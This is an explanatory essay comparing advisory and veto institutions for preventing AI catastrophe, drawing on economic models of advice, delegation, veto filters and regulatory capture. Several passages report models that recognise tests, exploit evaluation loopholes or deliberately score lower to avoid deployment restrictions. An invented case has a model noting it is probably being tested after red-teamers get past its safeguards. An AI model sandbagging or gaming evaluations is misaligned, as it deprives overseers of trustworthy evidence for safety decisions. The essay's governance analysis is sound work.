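# Advisory bodies and bodies with veto power for preventing AI catastrophe

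## What separates advising from blocking

Governments, companies and researchers have built or proposed many institutions to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, and these differ most in what they can do when they find a problem. An advisory body investigates, warns or recommends, and somebody else decides. A veto body can stop a developer from training a model, releasing it or keeping it in service, unless a court, legislature, minister or company board with the power to override that decision does so. The choice between them matters in practice. In June 2026 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, disabled two models for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The government lifted those controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude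 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

### Catastrophe, and the trouble with waiting for one

Discussions of AI catastrophe are mostly about people using AI to kill on a large scale or AI systems escaping human control. California passed a law in 2025 on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most advanced level in existence. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

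*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some think even human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

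Waiting for harm and then fixing the rules is how drug regulation developed. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, describes a liquid strep medicine that an American company began selling in 1937. The company had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity, and it contained a poison used in antifreeze. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect the remaining bottles. More than 100 people died, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

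This was a horrible way to learn, but it worked because doctors noticed the deaths within about a month and inspectors could physically retrieve what was left. Both conditions could fail for AI. A trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, amount to a single computer file, and no inspector can collect every copy once someone has stolen or published it. Severe loss of control is by definition an accident that nobody can correct afterwards.

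Acting early is also risky. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who move too soon may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues for resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk and warns that drastic interventions could make matters much worse. Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience distributes defences across society. A veto body is a chokepoint by design, so this objection applies to any plan that makes one the sole protection. It applies less to a veto that works alongside other defences.

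### The range of powers

An institution's powers can run from merely telling people things to withdrawing a permission it has already given.

| Power | What the body does | Can the developer go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Sets out findings and proposes nothing | Yes |
| Recommend | Proposes a course of action | Yes |
| Recommend, with a duty to respond | Proposes a course of action that the recipient must accept or publicly give reasons for rejecting | Yes, after answering |
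| Delay | Holds the activity for a fixed period | Not until the period ends |
| Attach conditions | Allows the activity on stated terms | Only on those terms |
| Suspend | Halts an activity already under way | Not until the body lifts the order |
| Refuse | Withholds permission | No |
| Revoke | Withdraws an earlier permission | No longer |

In the table, a body is still advising if decision-makers only have to respond to it, and it is blocking once it can delay their decisions. The report by Bengio and colleagues, to which more than 100 experts contributed, belongs at the very top because it makes no specific policy recommendations. The UN's climate panel takes a similar approach. Its motto, quoted in *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposed global bodies, is to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive." Companies have both kinds of body.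 Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* contrasts a Microsoft committee that advises the company's leadership with Meta's Oversight Board, whose decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram bind Meta.

A duty to respond to advice matters more than it may seem. The recipient still makes the decision but cannot quietly ignore the advice. An ombudsman, an official who receives complaints from citizens or employees, usually has no power to act on them. *Galactic Institutions*, an essay on safeguards against AI takeover, points out that an ombudsman can still draw attention to a problem and force a response.

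Some proposals for AI fall well into the lower half of the table. *Certified Safe* proposes that a regulator issue each approved model a card stating the legal conditions of its deployment. *International AI Institutions* describes a 2013 proposal by Wilson for a treaty that would require states to regulate or temporarily prohibit research if experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" about it. The review also describes Chowdhury's plan for a global body that could order changes to a generative AI model or halt its use.

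In practice, one power can have much the same effect as a stronger or weaker one. A condition that no developer can meet amounts to a refusal, and a suspension that the body renews every month is nearly the same. If a minister always follows a committee's advice, the committee has something close to a veto, whatever its founding statute provides. A regulator is only giving advice if the minister always reverses its refusals.

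### Five things that specify a veto

How much power a veto gives a body depends on what triggers it, what standard the body applies, who must prove the case, how long the block lasts and who can override it.

The trigger can be a fixed rule or a matter of judgement. Under *Certified Safe*, any model whose planned training would use more than a large, fixed amount of computation enters the approval process automatically. This rule is hard to dispute but blunt, and the proposal lists among its main difficulties that the threshold may fail to filter out safe models. Wilson's treaty would instead rely on experts to raise the alarm, which allows finer distinctions but opens the decision to lobbying from all sides.

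The standard sets how much danger is enough to block a project, or how much safety is enough to approve it. Wilson's wording, "reasonable grounds for concern", is a low bar for stopping research. *Certified Safe* instead calls for a list of specific requirements, written while the model is in training, that the developer must meet by experiment. The same test result could justify a ban under Wilson's wording and still allow the developer to meet every requirement on such a list.

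Inconclusive evidence keeps a model off the market if the developer bears the burden of proof, but allows its release if the regulator does. This matters more for AI than for most products, because the evidence is often poor. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. With such tests, the evidence will be inconclusive in many cases, and the burden of proof will often determine whether a model is released.

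A deadline can bind the regulator as well as the developer. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. If a regulator's tests take longer than its deadline, it has little practical power to block a product, even with a legal veto.

A veto that can be overridden freely is only advice, but if there is no override, developers and the public have no remedy when the body gets it wrong. *International AI Institutions* describes a proposal by Gutierrez in which an international body could issue "red notice" alerts about AI systems, and an arbitration board would hear complaints from developers and states that contest the alerts.

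### Prior approval and the emergency stop

Under prior approval, developers cannot proceed until the body gives permission. Under an emergency stop, they are free to act unless the body orders them to halt. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws this contrast for the United States, where emergency powers may allow the government to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, while approval regulation would try to prevent the emergency far in advance. *Certified Safe* mainly follows the model used for aircraft, in which a manufacturer tests prototypes on the ground and in flight, and may produce and sell the design only after the Federal Aviation Administration verifies the results.

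Prior approval and emergency stop powers have opposite effects when the body does nothing, whether because it lacks staff or because it hasn't noticed the problem. Prior approval then blocks every model, including the safe ones, while an emergency stop power lets every model go ahead, including the dangerous ones.

Rules that require prior approval also need to specify when in development it is required. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it, and notes that a deployment licence alone may be inadequate because someone could steal or leak the model before its release. *Certified Safe* accordingly puts its first gate before training starts.

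An emergency stop burdens the makers of safe models much less than requiring approval before release. But it only works if someone detects the danger and the order arrives in time and is effective. *International AI Institutions* warns that international countermeasures against a dangerous system already in use might be very difficult or far too slow. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but an order to that company does nothing about copies that other people have downloaded. The two powers can be combined, as when drug and aircraft regulators keep monitoring products after approving them.

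### Vetoes over restraint

So far "veto" has meant a power to stop somebody from doing something risky, but it can also mean a power to stop others from restraining them. In the UN Security Council, any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can defeat a substantive resolution by voting against it. That veto usually prevents collective action, so whatever the resolution aimed to halt continues.

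*International AI Institutions* describes Nindler's proposal for an international enforcement agency that could, in extreme cases, rely on force under the Security Council's powers. Any permanent member could then veto the use of force against its own developers. Company executives could hold a similar but less formal power. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues for a global halt to the race toward superintelligence and objects to giving AI executives a veto over efforts to shut down their own work.

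The voting rule alone doesn't determine which of these vetoes exists. Suppose an international body decides only by consensus. If its members must agree before anyone may train a very large model, each member holds a veto over proceeding. If training is lawful until they agree to forbid it, each holds a veto over restraint.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Writers on these institutions often call for "adversarial" design, and they can mean either of two things by it.

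One task is planning against an opponent who adapts. *Galactic Institutions* uses the television series *Battlestar Galactica* as its example. In the series, machines called Cylons spend forty years placing agents among humans and corrupting the software of the human fleet before they attack. The essay advises assuming that the other side has a plan, a specific list of actions that defenders can try to foresee and counter. Outside fiction, the opponent might be a thief, a developer that tunes its model to pass a known test, or conceivably the model itself. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of ability when told that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. A body that bases its veto on a test score has to account for this behavior.

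The other meaning is giving a person or a body the job of opposing the prevailing view, as a defence lawyer does in court. The danger here is that well-meaning people agree too early, which can happen without any enemy. Staff at the essay's invented institutions do some of this too. Their job is to imagine the worst, and they ask why a code for switching off the entire defence network exists at all.

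In the essay, those questions are enough to save humanity, although most of the institutions involved can only advise. This outcome depends on the assumption that the colonies "would have to be suicidal not to act" on the warnings. That may be true, but the dispute between advice and vetoes is mostly about whether people in charge do act on warnings, and a story can't settle that.

### Misses, false alarms and capture

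A body that judges models can miss a dangerous system and let it through, or raise a false alarm by blocking a safe system or flagging it as dangerous. A stricter standard usually leads to fewer misses but more false alarms.

Even fairly good tests can raise many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones will catch 18 dangerous models and miss 2. It will also flag 98 of the 980 safe models, so 98 of its 116 alarms will be false. An advisory body with this record wastes much of its audience's attention and may lose their trust, while a veto body keeps 98 safe models from users.

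Capture occurs when a body's decisions are skewed toward the interests of those it oversees, or of the politicians who control it. It can lead a regulator to approve everything, which produces misses and is what people tend to picture. It can equally produce false alarms that serve those interests, for instance when established companies persuade a regulator to hold back their smaller rivals. *International AI Institutions* cites a related objection from Howard, that centralised control over access to frontier AI would favour the AI laboratories that are already powerful. Advisory bodies can be captured too, but readers of a slanted report are free to disagree with it.

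### One release before two bodies

Larkfield, an invented company, plans to release a new model on 1 March and gives it to a government testing body on 1 February. The testers try 40 times to get round the safeguards and obtain help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, and they succeed three times. They can't tell whether those three answers would help a real attacker much. In several transcripts, the model's output also includes a remark that it is probably being tested, so they suspect the true success rate is higher.

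Suppose the body can only advise. On 20 February it recommends a two-month wait for stronger safeguards. Larkfield's directors read the report, note that a competitor will launch in the middle of March, add a filter against the three successful attacks and release the model on 1 March. If the directors had a duty to respond, they would have to publish their reasons, and outside researchers could criticize them, but the model would still be released. The advice still has some effect, because Larkfield would not have added the filter without it.

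In another version of this case, the body has a power of prior approval, with a 60-day deadline and the burden of proof on the company. The testers, the evidence and the report of 20 February are the same, except that the report ends in a refusal, so the release planned for 1 March does not happen. The directors now have to ask what would change the body's mind, rather than whether they find the risk tolerable. A filter against three known attacks probably won't be enough, because Larkfield has to show that the safeguards withstand new ones. It can do that work or ask the responsible minister to override the refusal.

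If the model was harmless, the advisory body's false alarm took up a few days of Larkfield's engineering time, while the veto body's made Larkfield miss its launch date and perhaps lose the market. If the model was dangerous, the advisory body's warning was correct, but the model is now in public use. If the testers had fallen behind and reported nothing, Larkfield would have released the model on 1 March under the advisory route, while prior approval would have held it back until at least 2 April, when the deadline ran out.

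Larkfield's managers also knew whether the body could block them or only advise them before they handed anything over. A company that thinks a body might refuse may look less hard for problems in its own model, or share less of what it finds.

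## What formal theory says about advice, vetoes and capture

Economists have modelled exchanges like the one between Larkfield and its testers since at least the early 1980s, usually to study interest rates, budgets or company projects. Their models leave out a great deal, but each has explicit conditions under which advice works or a veto is worthwhile, so it is fairly easy to see where AI fails to meet them.

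### An adviser who wants a different answer

The standard model of advice comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and the receiver can't check it.

Suppose testers advise a minister on how long to hold back a new AI model, anywhere from 0 to 100 days. More dangerous models need longer delays. The testers know the right delay, while the minister knows only that every length in that range is equally likely to be right. Her loss grows with the square of her error. The testers always want a delay 10 days longer than the one she would choose if she knew what they know. On a scale where 100 days equals 1, their bias, b, is 0.1.

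Honest reporting fails here because if the minister believed whatever number she heard, the testers would add 10 days to it. She would then subtract 10, they would add 20, and soon she would learn nothing from the numbers. A coarser message can still be informative, as a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives step by step. Suppose the testers say only whether the right delay is below or above a cutoff, t. The minister then picks the middle of the range she hears, which is t/2 for "below" and (1 + t)/2 for "above". The testers have no reason to lie if they are indifferent between the two messages when the right delay is exactly t. In that case they want t + b, so t + b must lie halfway between her two choices, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

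With b = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3. The testers can say "less than 30 days" or "more than 30 days", and the minister responds with 15 days or 65. She can't trust a more precise answer. Once b reaches 1/4, the cutoff falls to zero and nothing the testers say is informative. A smaller bias allows more messages, three if the testers want 5 extra days and seven if they want one. The general result holds, although *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) had to repair the original proof.

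In this uniform case, each range is 4b longer than the one below it (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*). This is a problem for safety bodies, because advisers known to favour caution can be precise about mild cases but only vague about severe ones. Their advice of "more than 30 days" covers both a model that needs a 31-day delay and one that needs 100. The pattern reverses for a committee of industry engineers who always want shorter delays. Their warnings are more precise than their reassurances, which makes the warnings very informative.

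The minister also has to know the adviser's bias, b, and with AI she may not. Some evaluators hope to work for a developer one day, and others have spent years worrying about extinction. Either background could bias their advice, but she has no known value of b for either group.

Advice can be more useful when the adviser has more than one thing to report on. In an example from Wolitzky, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. Advice to "buy something" is worthless, but the seller gains nothing by lying about which good is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, testers who want some model restricted, but don't care which, could be believable about which of two models is worse.

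A second adviser can help too. If two advisers both know the truth, the minister can believe them when they agree and do something both dislike when they don't, so neither gains by lying alone. Wolitzky warns that such a punishment may not be realistic. With AI, an indefinite freeze would hurt the developer, but cautious testers might welcome it.

### Handing over the decision

If the testers know more than the minister and she can't get them to tell her, she could let them decide. They would always choose a delay 10 days longer than she would like, but her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) would be smaller than if she decided herself. With no advice she picks 50 days, and her typical error is 29 days. Advice with two possible messages cuts it to about 18 days, and letting the testers decide cuts it to 10.

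*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) shows that delegating a decision is better than asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large compared with the decision-maker's own uncertainty. In the minister's case, delegating is better up to a bias of about 29 days. If the testers wanted 27 days more than she did, she wouldn't believe anything they told her, but she should still let them decide.

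Dessein also finds that a decision-maker who delegates but keeps a veto is typically worse off than one who delegates fully, unless their interests and the expert's conflict severely. A likely reason is that the expert then has to propose something the decision-maker will accept, which leaves the decision-maker guessing again at what the expert knows. This counts against letting a minister override a safety body, but only because of the information that may be lost. The model does not cover an override's value for correcting the body's mistakes.

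Much of this assumes a choice from a sliding scale, but the decision about a release is often just yes or no. For such decisions, *Accept or Reject* finds that informative advice produces the same outcome as outright delegation if the decision-maker has no information of her own. The expert recommends some doubtful cases along with the good ones, without distinguishing them, and she follows the advice because it is right often enough. Giving the expert formal power then changes the outcome only where she would have ignored the advice.

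Two further papers complicate the case for delegation. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias, and finds that for some degrees of conflict the minister does better by listening than by delegating. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* considers an expert who first chooses what to find out. An expert who will decide alone learns whatever serves his own choice, while one who has to persuade somebody else may have reason to learn things useful to both of them.

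### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

Finding things out takes work, and outsiders can't easily tell how hard an investigator tried. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that this is a reason to hire opposed advocates. Beniers, Dur and Swank explain and extend this argument in *Sequential Advocacy* (2003).

Suppose an official will approve a model on standard terms unless evidence turns up for stricter or looser terms. If both kinds turn up, they cancel out and the standard terms apply. Searching for either kind takes the same effort and succeeds 40% of the time. The official can't observe effort, so she pays a fee only when the evidence changes the terms.

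A single investigator on this contract earns the fee 40% of the time by looking for one kind of evidence. Looking for both kinds raises that only to 48%, because evidence of one kind cancels evidence of the other. To make the second search worthwhile for him, the official has to set the fee at 12.5 times the cost of a search, and she pays an average of six times that cost for the two searches. If she instead hires two people and pays each only when the decision goes his way, each earns the fee 24% of the time if he searches and never if he doesn't. A fee of about 4.2 times the cost of a search is then enough, and her total bill averages only twice the cost of a search, which is what the two searches themselves cost.

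For AI, this would mean assigning one team to show that a model is dangerous and another to show that it is safe. Developers tend to do the second job without being asked.

Beniers and colleagues show that it matters whether advocates search at once or in turn. If both search at once and one finds something early, the other can no longer win. He can at best return the decision to the standard terms, and he will keep looking only if the official pays for that outcome too, which means he sometimes collects a fee for doing nothing. Having the advocates work in turn avoids this waste, because the official can base the second one's fee on what the first one found. Most European governments prepare budgets this way, with spending ministries arguing for more money before the finance ministry looks for cuts. The drawback is a slower decision or a less thorough search, which could be a serious problem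 when a competitor is about to launch.

The model also assumes that nobody can forge or conceal evidence. This assumption fits AI poorly because developers control access to their systems and may limit where the advocate arguing that a system is dangerous can look. Experiments are needed to test whether people do search harder when they have a side to argue.

### A veto as a filter

How a body trades misses against false alarms depends partly on how many reviewers it takes to block a release. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) models an organisation with n reviewers that accepts a project if at least k of them approve. If k equals n, every reviewer holds a veto, and if k is 1, any reviewer can approve a project alone. Raising k means the organisation accepts fewer bad projects (misses) but rejects more good ones (false alarms). The best k depends on the share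 of good projects, the reviewers' error rates and how much harm each kind of error does. Sah and Stiglitz find that scrutiny isn't worthwhile when almost every project is good.

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 AI releases are dangerous, and that a reviewer catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the 990 safe ones. If she vetoes every release she flags, she blocks 8 dangerous releases and 99 safe ones. Assume that any dangerous model that gets through causes a catastrophe. The veto is then worthwhile if 8 catastrophes would do more harm than 99 wrongful blocks, so one catastrophe has to be more than about 12 times as harmful as one wrongful block.

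A second reviewer who is equally good, makes mistakes independently and has her own veto raises detection to 96%, because a dangerous model gets through only if both reviewers miss it (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%). False alarms rise to 19%, because a safe model now has to pass both reviews (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%). The second veto stops another 1.6 dangerous models but also blocks another 89 safe ones, so it is worthwhile only if a catastrophe does more than about 56 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

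Suppose a catastrophe does $1 billion of damage, the property damage figure in California's definition. If blocking a safe model costs $50 million, the ratio is 20, and the first veto is worth having but the second isn't. If it costs $10 million, the ratio is 100 and both are worth having.

There are other ways to use extra reviewers:

| Rule | Dangerous releases stopped, of 10 | Safe releases blocked, of 990 |
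|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who can block | 8.0 | 99 |
| Two reviewers, either can block | 9.6 | 188 |
| Two reviewers, both must object | 6.4 | 10 |
| Three reviewers, two must object | 9.0 | 28 |

Three reviewers who vote by majority beat the lone reviewer on both counts. Two separate vetoes improve on the majority vote only if a catastrophe is more than about 250 times as bad as a wrongful block. So a government that can afford more reviewers should often have them vote rather than give each one a veto. Sah and Stiglitz point out that an organisation could easily reach perfect decisions if reviews were free. Since they aren't, vetoes have the advantage that the second reviewer needs to look only at the 893 releases that the first one let through.

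These gains depend on the reviewers making separate mistakes. Reviewers of AI models may well share mistakes, since they are likely to rely on many of the same tests. If the second reviewer always reaches the same verdict as the first, her veto adds nothing. Suppose she repeats the first verdict on half of the dangerous models but still makes her own mistakes about safe ones. Detection then rises only to 88%, while false alarms still rise to 19%. Her veto stops 0.8 more dangerous models and adds the same 89 wrongful blocks, so the break-even ratio doubles to about 111.

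That lopsided pattern is plausible. A dangerous model that could detect when it was being tested might pass with every reviewer who ran the same tests. Reviewers might still disagree about safe models, because they interpret borderline results differently. They might also check less carefully if they know somebody else will check after them. Sah and Stiglitz set this last effect aside, though they acknowledge that an organisation's structure generally affects how its members judge.

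### When nobody knows the probabilities

The least realistic assumption for AI is that somebody knows the 1%, the 80% and the 10%. Sah and Stiglitz mention in a footnote that they take project quality as known. A bank can use years of past loans to estimate how many new ones will go bad, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Even after 100 releases without a catastrophe, the true rate could be 3% per release, because at that rate a run of 100 safe releases would still happen about one time in twenty. Past releases are also weak evidence about more capable models.

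The answer depends heavily on these numbers. If 5% of releases are dangerous, the first veto is worthwhile when a catastrophe is more than 2.4 times as harmful as a wrongful block. If 0.1% are dangerous, that threshold rises to about 125 times, and if the reviewer also catches only 20% of dangerous models rather than 80%, it rises to about 500. If she catches just 10% of them, the same rate at which she flags safe models, her alarms carry no information. Two honest experts could therefore reach opposite recommendations because their estimates differ.

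Extremely high stakes cause a different problem. With the original error rates, blocking every release is better than relying on two vetoes once a catastrophe is more than about 2,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, because two vetoes still let through 4% of dangerous models. Anyone who thinks human extinction is at stake will put the ratio well above 2,000. The calculation also averages over a long run of releases, which an extinction would end.

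A veto can also reduce the share of dangerous models, because developers who expect a refusal may fix a problem before submitting a model. If this cut the number of dangerous models from 10 to 5, a reviewer who catches 80% would let through 1 instead of 2. She would also stop 4 dangerous models rather than 8, so she would look less useful if judged by her number of refusals.

Whatever the numbers are, a second independent veto of the same quality needs higher stakes to justify it than the first did, as long as reviewers flag dangerous models more often than safe ones.

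### Advice that developers can ignore

Now suppose the reviewer can only warn. If developers heed a random half of her warnings, they hold back half as many dangerous models (4 instead of 8) and half as many safe ones (about 50 instead of 99).

Real developers wouldn't choose at random which warnings to heed, because they know their own models and may be able to tell a good warning from a bad one. If they heed 80% of the correct warnings and 20% of the mistaken ones, they hold back 6.4 dangerous models and only about 20 safe ones. A veto would then do better only if a catastrophe did more than about 50 times as much harm as a wrongful block. The best formal argument for advice seems to be that the people who receive it can combine it with what they already know.

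Companies must also want to act on the advice. After an alarm, the chance that the model really is dangerous is 8 in 107, or about 7.5%. Suppose a catastrophe does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful block, so that society would gain from stopping every flagged release. If a company would bear a tenth of that harm but the whole loss from holding back a safe model, the ratio for the company is only 10. Blocking is worthwhile only above a ratio of about 12, so the company will rationally release every model that the reviewer flags. A company is likely to bear only a small share of the harm from the largest disasters, because it can't lose more than it owns.

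A duty to respond could lead the company to comply with warnings. In this example, the company's expected gain from ignoring an alarm is about 18% of the cost of a wrongful block. The company will comply if publicly rejecting a warning would damage its reputation or lose it customers by more than that amount. For a company that bears only 1% of the harm, the expected gain rises to 85% of the cost of a wrongful block, and embarrassment alone probably won't be enough to make it comply.

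The mismatch also damages the advice, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. Reviewers who know that a company undercounts the harm have a reason to exaggerate, and its managers have a reason to discount what they hear.

### Vetoes over changing the rules

The political scientist George Tsebelis studied vetoes over laws and policies rather than individual projects. In his 2002 book *Veto Players*, he defined a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. He argued that policy becomes more stable as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart.

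Suppose three bodies have to agree on the minimum testing period for new models, and they want 30, 60 and 90 days. If the law now requires 20 days, all three would prefer 30, so they can agree on a change. If it requires anything from 30 to 90, every possible change makes at least one of them worse off, and the law stays as it is. Adding a fourth body that wanted 50 days would make no difference, but adding one that wanted 150 would extend the deadlock to any requirement from 30 to 150 days. The number of vetoes is therefore a poor guide to how hard the law is to change unless we also know what the veto holders want.

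Stability keeps outdated rules in place as well as good ones, and a rule tied to a particular test or amount of computing power could become outdated quickly. Where releases are lawful by default, each additional veto player makes restricting them less likely.

Tsebelis also argued that officials and judges have more freedom where there are many veto players, because politicians who can't agree on a new law can't easily overrule them. An AI regulator under a divided legislature might therefore be harder to override than its statute suggests, which is good only if the regulator still serves the public.

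### Is a veto more worth capturing?

*Virtuous Capture* (Wansley 2019) says that scholars disagree about which agencies have been captured, how that happened and what reforms, if any, would prevent capture.

George Stigler gave an influential economic explanation of capture in his 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. A government's power to forbid and compel is valuable to an industry, especially if it keeps newcomers out. A few large firms each gain a lot from a favourable rule, while many customers each lose a little and hardly notice, so only the firms organise. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. On this view, established AI developers might well lobby for a licensing body.

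Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, put more weight on information. Legislators rely on an agency because its staff can learn things about a firm that legislators can't. The staff can also keep quiet about what they learn, and the firm may reward them for it. An earlier version of the paper rejects the simple theory that the group willing to pay the most captures the regulator. The published version recommends reducing interest groups' stakes in regulation.

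Taken literally, this favours advice over vetoes. Suppose releasing a model on time is worth $50 million to a company. Its managers would pay up to that much to turn an otherwise certain refusal into an approval, but next to nothing to soften a report they are free to ignore. A rival might also pay a lot for a refusal.

But advice is also worth capturing if anyone follows it. If a minister follows the testers' advice half of the time, a favourable report is worth $25 million to the same company. If she always follows it, the report is worth $50 million, the same as with a veto. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) also doesn't sharply distinguish people who advise on someone else's behalf from those who decide, since firms try to influence both.

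Informal influence can also be harder to detect. The law can require a veto body to publish its decisions with reasons and allow appeals, so that outsiders can check whether it treats companies alike. If a company persuades an adviser to drop a paragraph before a report goes out, outsiders may never know that the paragraph existed. A company whose executives can sway the minister directly has captured the decision without going through any formal body. Companies have no reason to capture advisers whom everyone ignores, but those advisers offer little protection. For bodies with real influence, public reasons and a right of appeal probably matter more than whether they have a formal veto.

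The voting rule affects how many reviewers each side has to capture. If either of two reviewers can block a release, a company that wants a dangerous model approved has to win over both, while a rival that wants a safe one stopped needs only one. If both reviewers must object to block a release, the company needs only one and the rival needs both. If three reviewers decide by majority, the company and the rival each need two. Limiting how long a block can last also makes it less valuable to a rival, so Laffont and Tirole's recommendation can be used to design a veto as well as to argue against having one.

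De Chiara and Schwarz show that a firm may prefer to offer lenient regulators the prospect of a lucrative job rather than a bribe, because hiring is public and shows that the firm rewards leniency. A blanket ban on regulators joining the firms they oversee could make it hard for a testing body to recruit AI specialists. The paper finds that it is usually more efficient to make permission depend on what the regulator reported. For example, a tester who cleared a company's model might have to wait before joining it, while one who objected could join at once.

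Wansley argues that capture can be useful. When powerful interests block justified regulation, he suggests, the best strategy may be to strengthen other groups that will profit from the regulation in the long run. For AI, these might be insurers or firms that sell safety tests. They would have a reason to defend a safety body long after the public had lost interest, although the testing firms would also have a reason to demand unnecessary tests.

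## Blueprints for AI institutions that divide the two roles

Formal models usually start with a reviewer who already holds a veto, but people who design AI institutions have to decide who should get one, what triggers it and who can override it. Proposals since 2023 differ widely on these questions, and some don't cover overrides at all.

### Seven institutions and a Cylon attack

*Galactic Institutions* is the last post in a three-part series that the newsletter Artificial Futures published in 2026. The series proposes seven institutions. Five analyse problems and advise the legitimate governing bodies, and two hold vetoes. *Galactic Institutions* applies the scheme to the Cylon attack in *Battlestar Galactica*. It concentrates on the advisers and doesn't name the two veto bodies, so it leaves open what would trigger a veto and who could override one.

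The Cylons corrupt the fleet's software and also get the codes for the human defence network, through an agent who charms a vain scientist called Gaius Baltar. They then disable the network and kill all but about fifty thousand of the billions of humans. The survivors are in a convoy whose captain, Adama, had refused the software update.

The first of the seven institutions is a Scenario Laboratory, whose only job is to imagine how a catastrophe could happen. In the essay, the laboratory produces six scenarios, including a nuclear strike, infiltration of key staff and corrupted fleet software. It finds them by looking for existing weaknesses. For example, the Cylons know where the humans live, but the humans can't threaten to strike back because they don't know where the Cylons live. This makes a nuclear attack one of the most important scenarios, and the laboratory's main recommendation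 is to find the Cylons.

A Risk Monitoring Institution then looks for signs that any of the scenarios has begun. It might notice that several people close to senior officers appeared recently and have little known past. It might also treat Adama's refusal to update his ship as a sign of division in the fleet. The essay calls this a false flag and suggests it could still help by prompting preparations. But Adama's refusal is the reason anyone survives. A monitor with the power to order him to comply, rather than only report him, might have made him install the malware. This is a good argument for keeping the monitor advisory, though the essay doesn't make it.

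The ombudsman takes reports from anybody who thinks a person or a system is behaving oddly, and asks for no proof. Most of the reports are noise. According to the essay, infiltrators gather near people in power, so complaints about them will too. Suppose the ombudsman receives 10,000 complaints a year, of which about 100 normally concern people around the military leadership. If infiltrators cause 30 extra complaints, nobody will notice the change in the total, which varies by about 100 from year to year by chance. But complaints about people near the leadership will rise from 100 to 130, and that increase is three times their usual chance variation. The method fails if those complaints rise for some other reason, such as a poster telling soldiers to report strangers.

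Some parts of the scheme go unused. One body is meant to evaluate new enemy capabilities, but nobody captures a new Cylon model, so it sits idle for forty years. A power of retroactive financial annulment also has no use in the story. The essay presents this as realistic, since nobody can know in advance which institutions will matter. It also suggests that bureaucrats will keep improving their scenarios to justify their jobs. That may work for a laboratory that can always imagine something new, but a body with nothing to evaluate would probably struggle to keep its budget and best staff for forty years.

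The essay attributes much of the benefit to asking specific questions. The existence of a code for switching off the defence network implies that the network normally runs all the time, so officials should be asked why anybody would need to disable it and why a scientist holds the code. The essay compares this to someone wanting to remove the carbon monoxide alarm from your house. Officials who had to answer would probably install a backup, make the network easy to restart or take the code away from Baltar. These steps don't require a veto, only that somebody has to answer the questions.

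The institutions' warnings in the essay were written by someone who already knew how the attack worked, and three of the six scenarios describe parts of it: the nuclear strike, the infiltration and the corrupted software. A thought experiment like this can show how several weak signals might fit together, and it could reveal an attack that falls outside every institution's remit. It can't show how often real staff would think of the right scenario, or how many wrong ones would distract them from it. A harder test would specify the institutions first and then have someone else invent the attack.

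### Boards that can shut models down

The campaign group ControlAI starts from the opposite end, with the power to block. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn national AI safety institutes into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence:

- Developers would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used in training.
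- Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence above 10^17 operations per second, which is roughly the capacity of 100 Nvidia H100 chips.
- Companies that build on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if they added no significant capabilities.

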